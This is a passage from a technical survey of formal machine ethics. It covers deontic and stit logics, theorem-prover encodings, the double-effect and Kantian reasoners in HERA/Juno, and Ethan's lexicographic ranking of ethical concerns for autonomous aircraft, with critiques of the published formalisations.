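| Input/output logic, simplest version | no | yes |
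| Input/output logic, outputs reused | contradiction | contradiction |
| Input/output logic, with the constraint | no | no |

Under all the successful repairs, the robot should stay silent, but they differ on whether it still has a duty to deliver. For medicine, keeping the duty seems safer, so that the robot tries again or alerts someone. But a planner that tried to satisfy both g and ¬t would bring the medicine unannounced, which would break the second rule. The designer needs to specify that ¬t applies only while the delivery is missing.

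### What an agent ought to see to

The sentence "The patient ought to have her medicine" does not specify who should bring it. Stit logics, which are logics of agency, add an operator for an agent "seeing to it that" something happens. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes a stit model as a tree of moments that branches towards the future. A history is one complete path through the tree. At each moment, an agent's available actions divide the possible histories into groups, and choosing an action narrows the future to one group. The agent sees to it that p if p is true on every history in the group it has chosen.

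The philosopher John Horty assigned values to the histories to define what an agent ought to do. One action dominates another if it does at least as well whatever other agents and nature do, and better in some case. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. The agent ought to see to it that p if every optimal action guarantees p.

Suppose a care robot hears a patient fall and can either call a nurse or wait. The designer assigns these values:

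| | Patient is injured | Patient is unhurt |
|---|---|---|
| Call a nurse | 10 | 4 |
| Wait | 0 | 5 |

Calling is better if the patient is injured, and waiting is slightly better if the patient is uninjured. Neither action dominates the other, so the robot has no duty to call, even though waiting could be far worse. If an unnecessary call were worth 5 instead of 4, calling would dominate and become a duty.

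Makarova and Abbas use a variant that compares expected values, which avoids this weakness when probabilities are available. With a 30% chance of injury, calling has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, and waiting has 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so the robot ought to call. Their work and *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) both apply logics of this family to reinforcement learning.

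Stit logic handles the missed delivery by tying the robot's duties to the choices it has at each moment. While the robot can still deliver on schedule, its best action is to go and to tell the patient. Once it has missed the delivery, it can only speak or stay silent, and silence is better. It then has a duty to deliver only if it can still deliver late. Horty's definition also cannot produce conflicting duties when there are finitely many actions, because some action is always optimal and no action guarantees both p and ¬p. However, the designer has already settled the conflict between values by assigning numbers to the histories, which commits the robot to a utilitarian account of duty.

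The approach has exposed problems in rules meant for real cars. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* applied Horty's logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposed driving rules for automated vehicles. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) derived undesirable consequences from obligations of this kind and gave an algorithm for model checking them.

### Obligations in a theorem prover

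To check proofs in Horty's logic, a computer needs axioms as well as a model of branching histories. Yuko Murakami's *Utilitarian Deontic Logic* (2004) provided the axioms. Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello then encoded a proof system for the logic in a prover called Athena, as they describe in *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic* (2005).

In their hospital example, two robots in an intensive care unit each look after one patient. One patient is on life support, and the other needs very expensive pain medication. Some forms of utilitarianism could require a robot to end the first patient's life support so that her organs could save several other people. Humans therefore choose the ethical code, and a machine-checked proof establishes whether an action is permissible or obligatory under it. Since Op doesn't imply p, the proof doesn't establish what a robot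 will do unless the team also shows that the robot acts on its obligations.

Building a separate prover for each deontic logic takes a lot of work. LogiKEy, the method of Benzmüller and colleagues, avoids this by translating the logics into higher-order logic, which can make statements about properties and functions as well as objects. Existing tools can then do the proving. A formula φ becomes a function that takes a world and returns true or false. If R(w, v) means that v is ideal from the standpoint of w, the obligation operator is a single definition:

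(Oφ)(w) = ∀v: R(w, v) ⇒ φ(v)

Adding the assumption that every world has an ideal alternative lets the prover derive axiom D. A researcher can switch to a different logic by editing these definitions, without changing the prover.

The work takes place in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that can call automatic provers to try to prove a claim, and can also search for a small model in which the claim is false. The user works on three layers: the logic, an ethical or legal theory written in it, and particular cases. When a case gives an absurd result, the fault may lie in the theory or in the logic, and the user can change either.

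Benzmüller and colleagues report translations of standard deontic logic and both dyadic systems, with proofs that the translations are faithful. They report only first experiments with input/output logic, because its rules are procedures rather than statements that are true or false at a world. Their largest case study formalises Alan Gewirth's "Principle of Generic Consistency", an ethical theory that needs a richer logic than any robot rule in this section.

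Higher-order logic is undecidable, so no program can settle every question in it, and a proof search may run forever. Benzmüller and colleagues found that this often causes no problems, partly because simple deontic formulas translate into a decidable part of the logic.

### Obligations that last over time

Many duties have a deadline or must hold throughout a system's life, so researchers combine deontic and temporal operators. Priya T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, add "always", "eventually" and "until" to standard deontic logic. They then write axioms about ethical systems and derive theorems from them. For example, they use the axioms that a lack of fairness implies bias and that bias violates ethics to prove that a system that ever loses fairness will at some point violate ethics.

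Theorems like this are only as credible as their axioms. Another theorem states that a system that keeps learning will eventually be free of bias in deployment, but one of the axioms already asserts this. Another axiom counts any system as ethical if an external algorithm explains its decisions, and yet another counts every ethical system as permanently fair. Together, these two axioms imply that attaching an explanation tool to a biased system makes it fair.

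T.V. and Rao also tested five properties each of the reoffending-risk program COMPAS and a loan-prediction system. They used Z3, a satisfiability checker.

| COMPAS | Result | Loan prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| may assess people with prior offences | satisfied | must decide every application | satisfied |
| must assess without sensitive attributes | not satisfied | must approve people who meet the financial criteria | satisfied |
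| must not label people because of sensitive attributes | not satisfied | must treat similar applicants alike | not satisfied |
| must not label people who have no prior offences | not satisfied | must not decide by sensitive attributes | not satisfied |
| must eventually allow an appeal | satisfied | must allow rejected applicants to appeal | satisfied |

T.V. and Rao conclude that neither system is ethical, while stressing that they checked recorded decisions in example datasets and not the inner workings of deployed systems. The formulas do not support even this limited conclusion. For COMPAS, η means that a defendant is African-American and σ that the system labels the defendant a likely reoffender. The ban on labelling people because of race appears as ¬P(η ⇒ σ). Applying the definition of P gives:

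¬P(η ⇒ σ) = O¬(η ⇒ σ) = O(η ∧ ¬σ)

In words, the formula requires every defendant to be African-American and not to be labelled a likely reoffender. The matching formula for loans requires every applicant to be a woman whose application the system rejects. A system could fail both properties without discriminating against anyone. As in Chisholm's puzzle, the problem comes from combining an ordinary "if" with a deontic operator.

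Some of the successes are equally uninformative. The duty to decide every application is written as a duty to approve or not approve it, which any system fulfils. In the loan data, the encoding defines "may appeal" as true for exactly the rejected applicants, so the result uses no information about appeals.

The requirement to treat similar applicants alike is a better way to express non-discrimination, because discrimination involves a comparison. A system violates it by giving different decisions to two people with similar credit scores and incomes. The violation would not show that gender was the cause, since the applicants might differ in other relevant ways.

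Another problem is that the published Z3 code introduces obligation and permission as symbols without axioms. Z3 can then treat everything as obligatory, so a property that only asserts an obligation can't fail. The reported failure of the second COMPAS property must therefore depend on something missing from the published code.

Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025), instead use deontic ideas to build the model. Their unmanned aircraft has to taxi past obstacles and take off. An algorithm deletes transitions that involve an action they have labelled forbidden, such as turning right into an obstacle, and the aircraft stays where it is. They then use the model checker NuSMV to answer six questions about the remaining model, such as whether some path leads to take-off and whether the aircraft can ever encounter the second obstacle.

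With 3 to 40 obstacles, every query took less than 120 milliseconds. The results table gives the running times but not the answers, so the study is mainly evidence that the method is fast at this size. A positive answer to the take-off question would show only that a safe route exists, not that the aircraft will follow it. None of the six queries contains a deontic operator, and the model leaves out what happens after the aircraft breaks a rule, so it can't express contrary-to-duty obligations. According to *Formal Raising*, Ghosh and Smith's later work also covers changes of context and multiple agents.

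### Matching the logic to the task

If a team only requires that a system never takes certain actions, it can write that requirement in temporal logic and use a mature model checker. Deontic operators become worthwhile when the team has to reason about broken duties, exceptions or who is responsible.

| Task | Suitable logic | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stating duties that never conflict and have no follow-up duties | standard deontic logic | decidable, but fails on broken and conflicting duties |
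| Deciding what to do after a violation | dyadic logic | someone must choose which facts count as given; good support in Isabelle/HOL |
| Following a code with exceptions and priorities | defeasible deontic logic | fast, but new rules can overturn old conclusions |
| Tracing each duty to a written rule | input/output logic | versions give different verdicts; early support in Isabelle/HOL |
| Assigning duties among several agents | stit logic with Horty's ought | requires values for histories; few specialised tools |
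| Handling deadlines and lasting duties | temporal deontic logic | more expressive versions are harder to check |

Adding time can make automated reasoning slow. T.V. and Rao note that deciding whether a formula of linear temporal logic can be true is already PSPACE-complete, which in practice means exponential time in the worst case. Some combinations with deontic operators are EXPTIME-hard, so exponential time is unavoidable for them. Restricting the language can help. In *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges* (2025), Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues express norms over time in answer set programming, a form of logic programming with established solvers. They also translate part of their logic into ordinary temporal logic with only a polynomial increase in size. Researchers are adding time to stit logic as well, as in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*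 (2025).

Before choosing a logic, a team can write down one case from its own application where a duty is broken and one where duties conflict, decide what the robot should do in each, and check which candidate logics give those answers. If the hard cases are all emergencies in which every option breaks some rule, ranking the harms, as the aircraft's ethical policy does, may be simpler than using any logic of obligation.

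## Encoding the doctrine of double effect and Kantian ethics

SLEEC rules cover situations that their writers anticipated, whereas a moral theory provides a test for any action, including unforeseen ones. To apply that test, a program needs information besides the theory: what each action would cause, which effects are good or bad, and what the agent is trying to achieve.

Researchers have encoded both the doctrine of double effect and Kantian ethics. Under the doctrine of double effect, which has its roots in Catholic theology, an agent may cause harm as a side effect of doing good but not as a means of doing good. In Kantian ethics, whether an action is right depends on the principle on which the agent acts.

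### A causal model of a smart home

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) presented the software library HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) in *The HERA Approach to Morally Competent Robots*. HERA evaluates an action under several principles, including utilitarianism and double effect, and a robot can ask a person for advice when the principles disagree. Juno is a later version of HERA built inside MCAPL, so researchers can use the AJPF model checker to verify agents that rely on Juno.

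Dennis and Fisher describe a Juno model of a smart home that can turn on the lights and try to evacuate the residents. Suppose there is a fire at night. The model has these parts:

- Actions: turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation. The house can do either, both or neither.
- Background facts: there is a fire.
- Consequences: the lights are on, people can see, people leave the house, people are safe, and there is danger in the house.
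- Mechanisms: formulas that determine when each consequence occurs.
- Utilities: −1 for the lights being on, because they use resources, and +10 for people being safe.
- Intentions: the house turns on the lights so that the lights are on, and attempts an evacuation so that people leave.

The printed model has four mechanisms, in which ∨ means "or":

- lights_on := turn_lights_on
- people_can_see := lights_on ∨ daylight
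- people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt ∧ people_can_see
- people_are_safe := people_leave_house ∨ ¬danger_in_house

Nothing in this list connects the fire to danger. The slide set *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) includes the missing mechanism, which is that a fire puts the house in danger.

The program uses the mechanisms to calculate what happens under each option and to determine what causes what. Its test for causation is a "but-for" test, in which x causes y if both are true and y would have been false if x had been false. The program makes x false, disconnects x from its own mechanism so that it stays false, and recalculates everything else. If the lights are off at night, people can't see, so they don't leave and aren't safe. The lights being on is therefore a cause of people being safe. During the day it would not be, because people could see anyway.

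Juno then permits an action if it meets five conditions, where u stands for utility:

1. The action itself is not bad: u(action) ≥ 0.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence: u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended consequence c.
3. The agent intends something good: u(c) > 0 for at least one intended consequence c.
4. No bad consequence is a cause of a good one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences that occur add up to more than 0.

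A person has to write every part of HERA's causal model. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, identifies this as an important concern because an agent cannot revise the model when it encounters new information or a new environment.

### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, but their reasoner ruled this out. They attribute this to the ban on bad means. The lights being on has a utility of −1 and is a cause of people being safe, so the house would be using something bad to achieve something good. The ban applies even though the utility of safety is ten times as large as the disutility of the lights. Because the negative utility is attached to the lights themselves, the house could never turn them on for anyone's benefit.

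This diagnosis is correct but incomplete. The printed model also has the house intend the lights to be on, which is a bad consequence. The only other consequence the house intends is people leaving the house, and the model lists no utility for that. If an unlisted utility counts as zero, the house intends nothing good.

A fire at noon illustrates the second problem. Everyone gets out, and nothing bad happens because the house can leave the lights off. The evacuation is still impermissible, because the house intends only that people leave, which has a utility of zero. Dennis and Fisher call their example a simplified version, so a fuller model may have avoided this. The version in Dennis's slides is no better, because it gives people leaving the house a utility of −1. Even in daylight, leaving would then be an intended bad consequence and a bad means to safety.

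Doing nothing during the fire is also impermissible, because it has a total utility of zero and no good intention behind it. None of the four options is permissible at night. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) define Juno so that an agent with no permissible action does nothing. A house running on this cycle would therefore leave people in the fire by default, even though it had not judged that option to be better than the others.

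Juno's developers could not agree on how to resolve the example. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on, which would make the lights themselves neutral and give electricity use a utility of −1. If the program sets electricity use to false and leaves the lights on, people can still see, so the bad consequence is no longer a means to safety.

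The table shows how this repair changes the verdict on turning on the lights and evacuating at night, treated as a single action. The last column adds a second change, in which the house intends people to be safe.

| Condition | Printed model | Cost moved to electricity use | Cost moved and safety intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action not bad in itself | passes | passes | passes |
| Nothing bad intended | fails (lights on, −1) | passes (lights on, 0) | passes |
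| Something good intended | fails | fails | passes (safety, +10) |
| No bad means to a good end | fails | passes | passes |
| Positive total | passes (+9) | passes (+9) | passes (+9) |

The proposed repair is therefore not enough alone. It may fix even less than the table suggests, because Dennis and Fisher's formula for the second condition has > where their explanation has "greater than or equal to". The formula also forbids intending a neutral consequence, so under it the repaired model would fail the second condition too.

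In their 2021 paper, Dennis and colleagues found that people had trouble specifying the goals of each action, so they had designers list goals for the whole system. Juno then treats a consequence as a goal of an action if it is on the list and the action causes it. In a fire at night, turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation both cause people to be safe, so if safety is on the list, it is a goal of both actions. Dennis and colleagues built this rule for a Kantian reasoner, but the same idea would supply the missing element of double effect, a good intention.

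### Reading an agent's intentions

Juno's double-effect model lists intentions in a table. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) instead derives them in a logic with operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. If an agent knows its situation and correctly believes that it has a duty there, it intends to fulfil that duty.

Their conditions resemble Juno's, with a few differences. The action must not be forbidden, and its net utility up to a chosen time must exceed a chosen threshold. They also propose that the agent should wish it didn't have to act, but leave this condition out of the formal version because reasoning about such wishes is computationally hard.

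They also define "means" differently. To test whether one effect is a means to another, they remove every statement about the objects involved in the first effect and check whether the second still occurs. If a thrown stone breaks a window, removing the stone leaves the window intact, so the throw was a means. The printed formula instead keeps the statements about the stone and removes the others, which looks like a slip. They admit the definition is imperfect. When someone hits a window with a bat, for example, the test removes the window along with the bat.

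Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the conditions on the trolley problem, with two people in danger instead of five, and on a variant in which the agent can save the two only by pushing someone in front of the trolley. Given an obligation to save the two people, their program classified diverting the trolley as permissible and the push as impermissible, because the push uses the victim's death as a means. People in psychological experiments tend to give the same verdicts. Checking the condition on means took less than half a second in each case.

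The approach can also check existing systems, but only if their intentions are accessible. Suppose two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. The first car has learned to value killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the second complies with the doctrine. Testing the cars in that situation could not distinguish them, because they behave identically.

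Utilities cannot show what an agent intends either, because an agent may value an outcome without intending it. Most people would like to win a million dollars but do not intend to, since they don't expect to succeed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that a complete black box cannot be verified against the doctrine. Asking such a system about its intentions would help only if it reported them honestly. A BDI agent avoids this problem because it represents its intentions explicitly.

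### From single actions to whole plans

Robots usually carry out sequences of actions, and judging each action separately can give the wrong result, because an action that does some harm now may be necessary for a much greater benefit later. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel therefore apply ethical principles to entire plans.

Their model includes an initial state, the actions available to the agent, and events that happen by themselves, such as the trolley moving forward. The agent's goals take the place of its intentions. A plan satisfies double effect if:

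- none of its actions is bad in itself,
- at least one of its goals is good and none is bad,
- no harm that remains at the end was a means to a goal,
- the final state has a positive total utility.

The difficult part is defining when one effect in a plan is a means to another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggested that this is so if an action in the plan requires the first effect and a later action produces the second. Lindner and colleagues gave a counterexample in an earlier version of their paper. A robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob first and Alice second. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and a later action gives Alice hers. Under the suggested definition, Bob's wanting tea is therefore a means to Alice having tea, although the two are unrelated.

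Lindner and colleagues also use a but-for test here. They delete an effect from the plan and check whether the rest still achieves the goal. This is harder when an effect occurs more than once. Suppose a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that people can see an object. Deleting the light from one source changes nothing because the other is enough, so the test has to delete both. But if the robot presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses doesn't change the lamp's final state, while deleting only one does. The definition therefore counts an effect as a means if deleting at least one subset of its occurrences would prevent the goal. An effect that occurs 20 times has about a million subsets of occurrences.

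This search affects how hard it is to verify a plan. Lindner and colleagues proved the following results:

| Principle | What the check has to consider | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology: no action is bad in itself | each action in the plan | polynomial |
| Do no harm: the plan causes no harm | versions of the plan with some actions removed | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | versions of the plan with some effects removed | co-NP-complete |
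| Utilitarianism: no reachable outcome is better | all alternative plans | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law: no other plan would avoid a harm that occurs | all alternative plans | PSPACE-complete |

Checking the last four can take exponential time with known algorithms. Utilitarianism and Asimov's law are probably harder to check than double effect, because a plan can fail them because of something completely different the robot could have done. A team that wants to check long plans quickly may therefore have a practical reason to prefer double effect to utilitarianism, even though double effect has a more complicated definition.

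Lindner and colleagues applied their definition to the trolley problems, this time with five people in danger, and reached the usual verdicts. Pulling the lever is permissible, but pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley is not, both because they gave pushing a negative utility and because his death is a means to saving the five.

The second reason depends on how the model is written. It has a single fact, "dead on the track", that combines the man's death with his position. If a modeller used two separate facts instead, the trolley would stop because the man is on the track, which is neutral in itself, and his death would be a side effect. Deleting the death would leave the five people alive, so the plan would pass the test on means.

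Dennis and Fisher propose the same change for the lights. Separating the electricity from the light seems reasonable, but separating the man's death from the collision seems like cheating. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the formal conditions do not distinguish the acceptable separation from the unacceptable one.

Another limitation is that the definition covers only harm that remains in the final state. A plan in which a robot injures someone as a means to its goal and then treats the injury might still pass. Lindner and colleagues point out that a modeller can prevent this by adding a fact that becomes true when harm occurs and stays true.

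### Using people as means

Immanuel Kant gave several formulations of the categorical imperative, his fundamental moral principle. According to the second, people must not treat anyone merely as a means. Lindner and Bentzen implemented this formulation in HERA, as they describe in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018).

The reasoner uses the same kind of causal model, but replaces the utilities with a table of how each action or consequence affects each person. Someone is an end of an action if one of its goals affects them positively. Someone is a means if the action works by bringing about something that affects them, for better or worse. The action is permissible if everyone who is a means is also an end:

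∀p: means(p) ⇒ end(p)

Dennis and colleagues tried Kantian and utilitarian ethics on a smart home with noisy children, who become quiet when the house turns on a games console. If a parent wants to watch television, turning on the console would use the children as a means to an end that doesn't benefit them, so the Kantian house leaves it off. If the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, the children benefit from the goal, so the Kantian house may turn it on. The utilitarian house turns it on in both cases.

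The difference between the two cases depends on one table entry, which records that wrapping presents affects the children positively. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, objects that this notion of being affected is informal and subjective. The principle also only rules actions out. On a quiet evening, it does not favor turning on the lights over evacuating everyone, so Dennis and colleagues use the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the permissible actions.

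The main purpose of their paper is to let such a model change with its context. Each context has a condition, such as "it is night and people are awake", and a list of changes to make when the condition is true. For instance, leaving the house normally has a small negative utility, but this becomes zero during a fire. Before each decision, Juno restores the default model and applies the changes for every context that currently holds. Contexts that can occur together must not assign different values to the same thing, so the order of the changes doesn't matter.

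People may edit these contexts while the system is in use, and an edit could have dangerous effects that they don't notice. Dennis and colleagues therefore used AJPF to check a safety property in every possible combination and sequence of contexts:

□( B(fire) ⇒ ◊D(evacuate) )

The formula means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. AJPF proved this for the utilitarian and Kantian agents, but the paper reports no such proof for double effect. The property also does not guarantee that anyone gets out. In the double-effect model, people can leave only if they can see, so a house that attempted an evacuation in the dark would satisfy the formula even though nobody could leave.

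### Testing a maxim as a universal law

Kant's first formulation, which is more abstract, says that people should act only on maxims that they could will, without contradiction, to be universal laws that everyone follows. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, such as "I will make a false promise in order to get money".

Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction makes a maxim wrong. Under the logical interpretation, a maxim is wrong if its action would be inconceivable once everyone did it, as false promises would be if the practice of promising disappeared. Murder is difficult to rule out this way because it doesn't depend on a practice. The teleological interpretation appeals to natural purposes that all rational agents supposedly have. Under the practical interpretation, which Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill defend, a maxim is wrong if its action would no longer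 achieve its purpose once everyone acted on it.

Both recent formalizations use the practical interpretation. In *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), Singh wrote the test in the dyadic deontic logic of Carmo and Jones and ran it in the proof assistant Isabelle. Singh's maxims consist of circumstances, an act and a goal, while maxims in Olson's logic, FULL (Formula of the Universal Law Logic), have only an action and a purpose. FULL adds operators for causing and willing, which Olson uses to explain why an action becomes ineffective. Olson wrote the proofs by hand and doesn't report an implementation.

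In Olson's main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers falsely promising Jan that she will repay a loan. Her maxim is:

For( Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli) )

To turn this into a universal law, FULL replaces the names with variables:

∀a: Wills(a, HasTravelMoney(a)) ⇒ ∃b: Does(a, falsePromise(b))

So everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The test assumes that Karli wills both this law and her own maxim, and the maxim is impermissible if a contradiction follows. The proof relies on three background facts:

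1. Somebody else also wants travel money. Under the universal law, that person makes a false promise.
2. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. So nobody believes them.
3. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it. So Karli's promise won't get her the money.

But in acting on the maxim, Karli takes her promise to be a way of getting the money. She therefore wills both that the promise works and that it doesn't, which is a contradiction.

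Olson applies the test to two other maxims:

| Maxim | Background facts | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| murder a rival candidate to get a job and keep it | someone else wants to be hired over Karli; murder secures a job only if nobody murders the murderer | the murder both secures the job and doesn't |
| never help anyone, to have more leisure | everyone wants leisure; nobody can live without help from someone else | Karli is both alive and not alive |

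Kant calls the bans on murder and false promises perfect duties, which always apply. The third case gives an imperfect duty to help somebody at some point. FULL can distinguish the two kinds by the type of contradiction. In the first two cases, the action fails to achieve its purpose, while in the third, Karli wills the loss of something she needs in order to will anything. Olson also considers a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save their life. This would still save lives if everyone did it, so the maxim is permissible, whereas a simple rule against causing harm would need an exception for surgery.

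Olson claims that FULL reaches these verdicts using only ordinary facts about the world, without moral rules. But the verdicts are very sensitive to those facts. In the promising case, the second fact implies that one false promise by anyone destroys all trust. Karli's own lie is therefore enough to make her promise useless, so the contradiction follows without the universal law, and the example doesn't test Kant's idea. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional lies and plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few" to express this.

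The murder proof does use the universal law, but it depends on the fact that someone else wants to be hired over Karli. Without that fact, nobody would have a reason to murder her, so the contradiction would disappear and the murder would be permissible. Olson replies that Karli can never be certain that she has no competitors. That may justify including the fact, but it makes the wrongness of murder depend on a risk to the murderer.

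FULL also gives an odd account of the duty to help others. It defines an action as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. Since refusing everyone help for the sake of leisure is impermissible, Karli is obligated to help someone for the sake of leisure, whereas Kant's duty is to help people because they need it.

The test is also harder to automate when a maxim is permissible. A program can prove a maxim impermissible by deriving a contradiction, but to prove it permissible, the program must show that no contradiction follows. No general procedure can do this for a logic as expressive as FULL.

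### Choosing the description of the maxim

The same act can be described in many ways. Olson notes that someone could truthfully describe Karli's murder of Jan as destroying a collection of cells. The background facts about murder don't mention cells, so the test might yield no contradiction and permit the act. A designer who wanted a particular verdict could get it by choosing suitable words.

Including circumstances gives the designer even more freedom. A maxim of lying "on a Tuesday, to a person named Jan, when nobody else needs money" is so narrow that making it universal would change almost nothing. Olson leaves circumstances out of FULL partly for this reason, but accepts that context matters and that a later version should include it safely.

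O'Neill replies that the test applies to the maxim the agent acts on, not to every true description of the act. Karli is trying to remove a rival, so a maxim about cells misrepresents her reasons. This reply works less well for software, because a programmer chooses the names of a BDI agent's goals and plans, and a plan named "destroyCells" can run the same code as one named "murder".

Barbara Herman argues that people need some moral knowledge before they can use the test. They use what she calls rules of moral salience to identify which features of an act a maxim has to mention, such as the fact that it kills someone. A designer could give a program such rules, but would then be writing down the moral intuitions that FULL was supposed to make unnecessary. Olson concedes that the logic may only reduce the need for these intuitions, and for now assumes that each maxim comes with a suitable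 description.

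## Ranking violations and proving that the least bad plan is chosen

In the smart home at night, the doctrine of double effect ruled out every option, so the house did nothing about the fire. An aircraft running out of fuel cannot default to doing nothing, because it will come down somewhere even if every site is bad. For cases like this, Dennis and colleagues built an agent that ranks its options by the harm they risk and takes the least bad one. They described it in a 2013 conference paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, and returned to the method in a 2016 journal article.

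### Concerns, ranks and contexts

An ethical concern is a single thing the system should avoid causing or allowing, such as harm to people. A stricter design, Ronald Arkin's governor for military aircraft, vetoes any action that breaks a rule. Dennis and colleagues instead treat concerns as soft constraints, which the agent may violate when it has nothing better to do. An ethical policy puts the concerns in order of how bad it is to violate them. Their example policy, worst first, is:

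1. harming people
2. harming animals
3. damaging the aircraft itself
4. damaging property

Unlike contrary-to-duty obligations, which depend on an earlier breach, all the concerns in an ethical policy apply at the same time.

An agent can't tell from general concerns which movements are dangerous. Moving ten metres to the left may hurt someone when the aircraft is on the ground, but is probably harmless in the air. Dennis and colleagues therefore write a more specific policy for each context. In their prototype, the contexts are phases of flight, such as taxiing or landing. Each policy entry has the form E(c, φ, i), which means that outcome φ violates a concern in context c, with rank i. A higher rank is worse, and two outcomes can share a rank.

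A separate planner proposes plans and labels each one with the concerns it risks violating. The agent compares these labels and doesn't work out the consequences of the plans itself.

### Comparing two plans

The agent first compares how many concerns of the highest rank each plan violates, and the plan that violates fewer is more ethical. If the numbers are equal, the agent compares the plans at the next rank down, and continues until it finds a difference. Two plans that tie at every rank are equally ethical. This is a lexicographic order, like the letter-by-letter order of words in a dictionary.

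The definition printed in 2013 is harder to follow. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of concerns that plans p₁ and p₂ violate. Then p₁ is more ethical than p₂ if either of these clauses is true:

1. Some concern in S₂ has a higher rank than every concern in S₂.
2. For some rank i, S₁ has fewer concerns of rank i than S₂ does, and for each concern in S₁ with a rank above i, there is exactly one concern in S₂ of the same rank.

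Clause 1 can never be true as printed, because no concern can outrank itself. The second "S₂" in it should almost certainly be "S₁". In her 2023 slides, Dennis compares the worst concern that each plan violates, which supports this correction. The misprint is harmless because clause 2 covers the same case. If the worst concern in S₂ has rank i and outranks everything in S₁, then S₁ has no concerns of rank i or above, which makes clause 2 true.

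Clause 2 has a separate problem, because on a literal reading it can make each of two plans more ethical than the other. Suppose plan A violates two concerns of rank 5, and plan B violates one of rank 5 and one of rank 3. B is more ethical because it violates fewer concerns of rank 5. But A is also more ethical than B, because it violates fewer of rank 3 and for each of its rank-5 concerns there is exactly one in B. Requiring each concern in S₁ to be matched with a different concern in S₂ removes the contradiction, and the definition then gives the rank-by-rank comparison.

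The slides also use a different tie-breaking rule: when the worst concerns are equally bad, the plan with more violations is worse, whatever the ranks of the others. For example, suppose one plan has violations of ranks 5, 1 and 1, another has violations of ranks 5 and 4, and the two rank-5 concerns are different. The first plan is better under the 2013 definition but worse under the version in the slides. Anyone who reimplements the method has to decide which rule to use.

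### Three bad places to land

In the 2013 low-fuel scenario, the aircraft cannot find a safe landing site, and the planner returns three unsafe ones. The table shows which concerns landing at each site could violate.

| Concern | Rank | Field with power lines | Field with people | Empty public road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not collide with people | 5 | no | yes | no |
| Do not damage critical infrastructure | 4 | yes | no | yes |
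| Do not collide with objects on the ground | 3 | yes | no | no |
| Do not break the 500-feet rule on low flying | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Do not damage own aircraft | 1 | yes | no | no |

At rank 5, only the field with people has a violation, so it is the worst site. The other two tie at rank 4. At rank 3, the field with power lines has a violation and the road has none, so the agent lands on the road.

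A simpler program might add up the ranks. The totals are 10 for the power lines, 7 for the people and 6 for the road, so it would still choose the road. But if the road were unavailable, this program would land among the people, because 7 is less than 10. Three lesser violations would have outweighed a collision with a person. Under the rank-by-rank comparison, no number of lesser violations can outweigh such a collision.

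### The Ethan language

Dennis and colleagues implemented the method in Ethan, a prototype language that extends the BDI language Gwendolen. When an Ethan agent has no ordinary plans left to try for its current goal, it sends the planner the goal and a list of the relevant concerns. It does not send their ranking, so the aircraft does not have to reveal its ethical policy. When the planner returns the labelled plans, the agent tries the most ethical one, and if that fails, the most ethical of those that remain.

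The researchers wrote a small stand-in for each scenario, with the plans and labels already filled in, instead of building a general planner. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, explain why the agent and planner are separate. An aircraft in an emergency may need planning or learning software that is inherently hard to verify, but the agent that chooses among the results is simpler.

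A retired fast-jet navigator and a private pilot helped devise the scenarios. In one, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on the runway, and a manned aircraft is crossing ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has wandered into the area on the right. In the paper's text, a collision with the manned aircraft has the highest rank, but the program listing numbers the same four concerns in the opposite direction.

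| Plan | Concerns at risk | Ranks in the text | Ranks in the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | airport hardware, own aircraft | 2, 1 | 3, 4 |
| Turn right | people, own aircraft | 3, 1 | 2, 4 |
| Continue | manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turns left, which follows from the ranks in the text. With the ranks in the listing, it would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. The listing is probably a misprint, because the one for their next scenario numbers the ranks in the same direction as the text. As with a policy that ranks property above people, only a check on the outcome, such as "the aircraft continues only if it cannot turn", would reveal the mistake.

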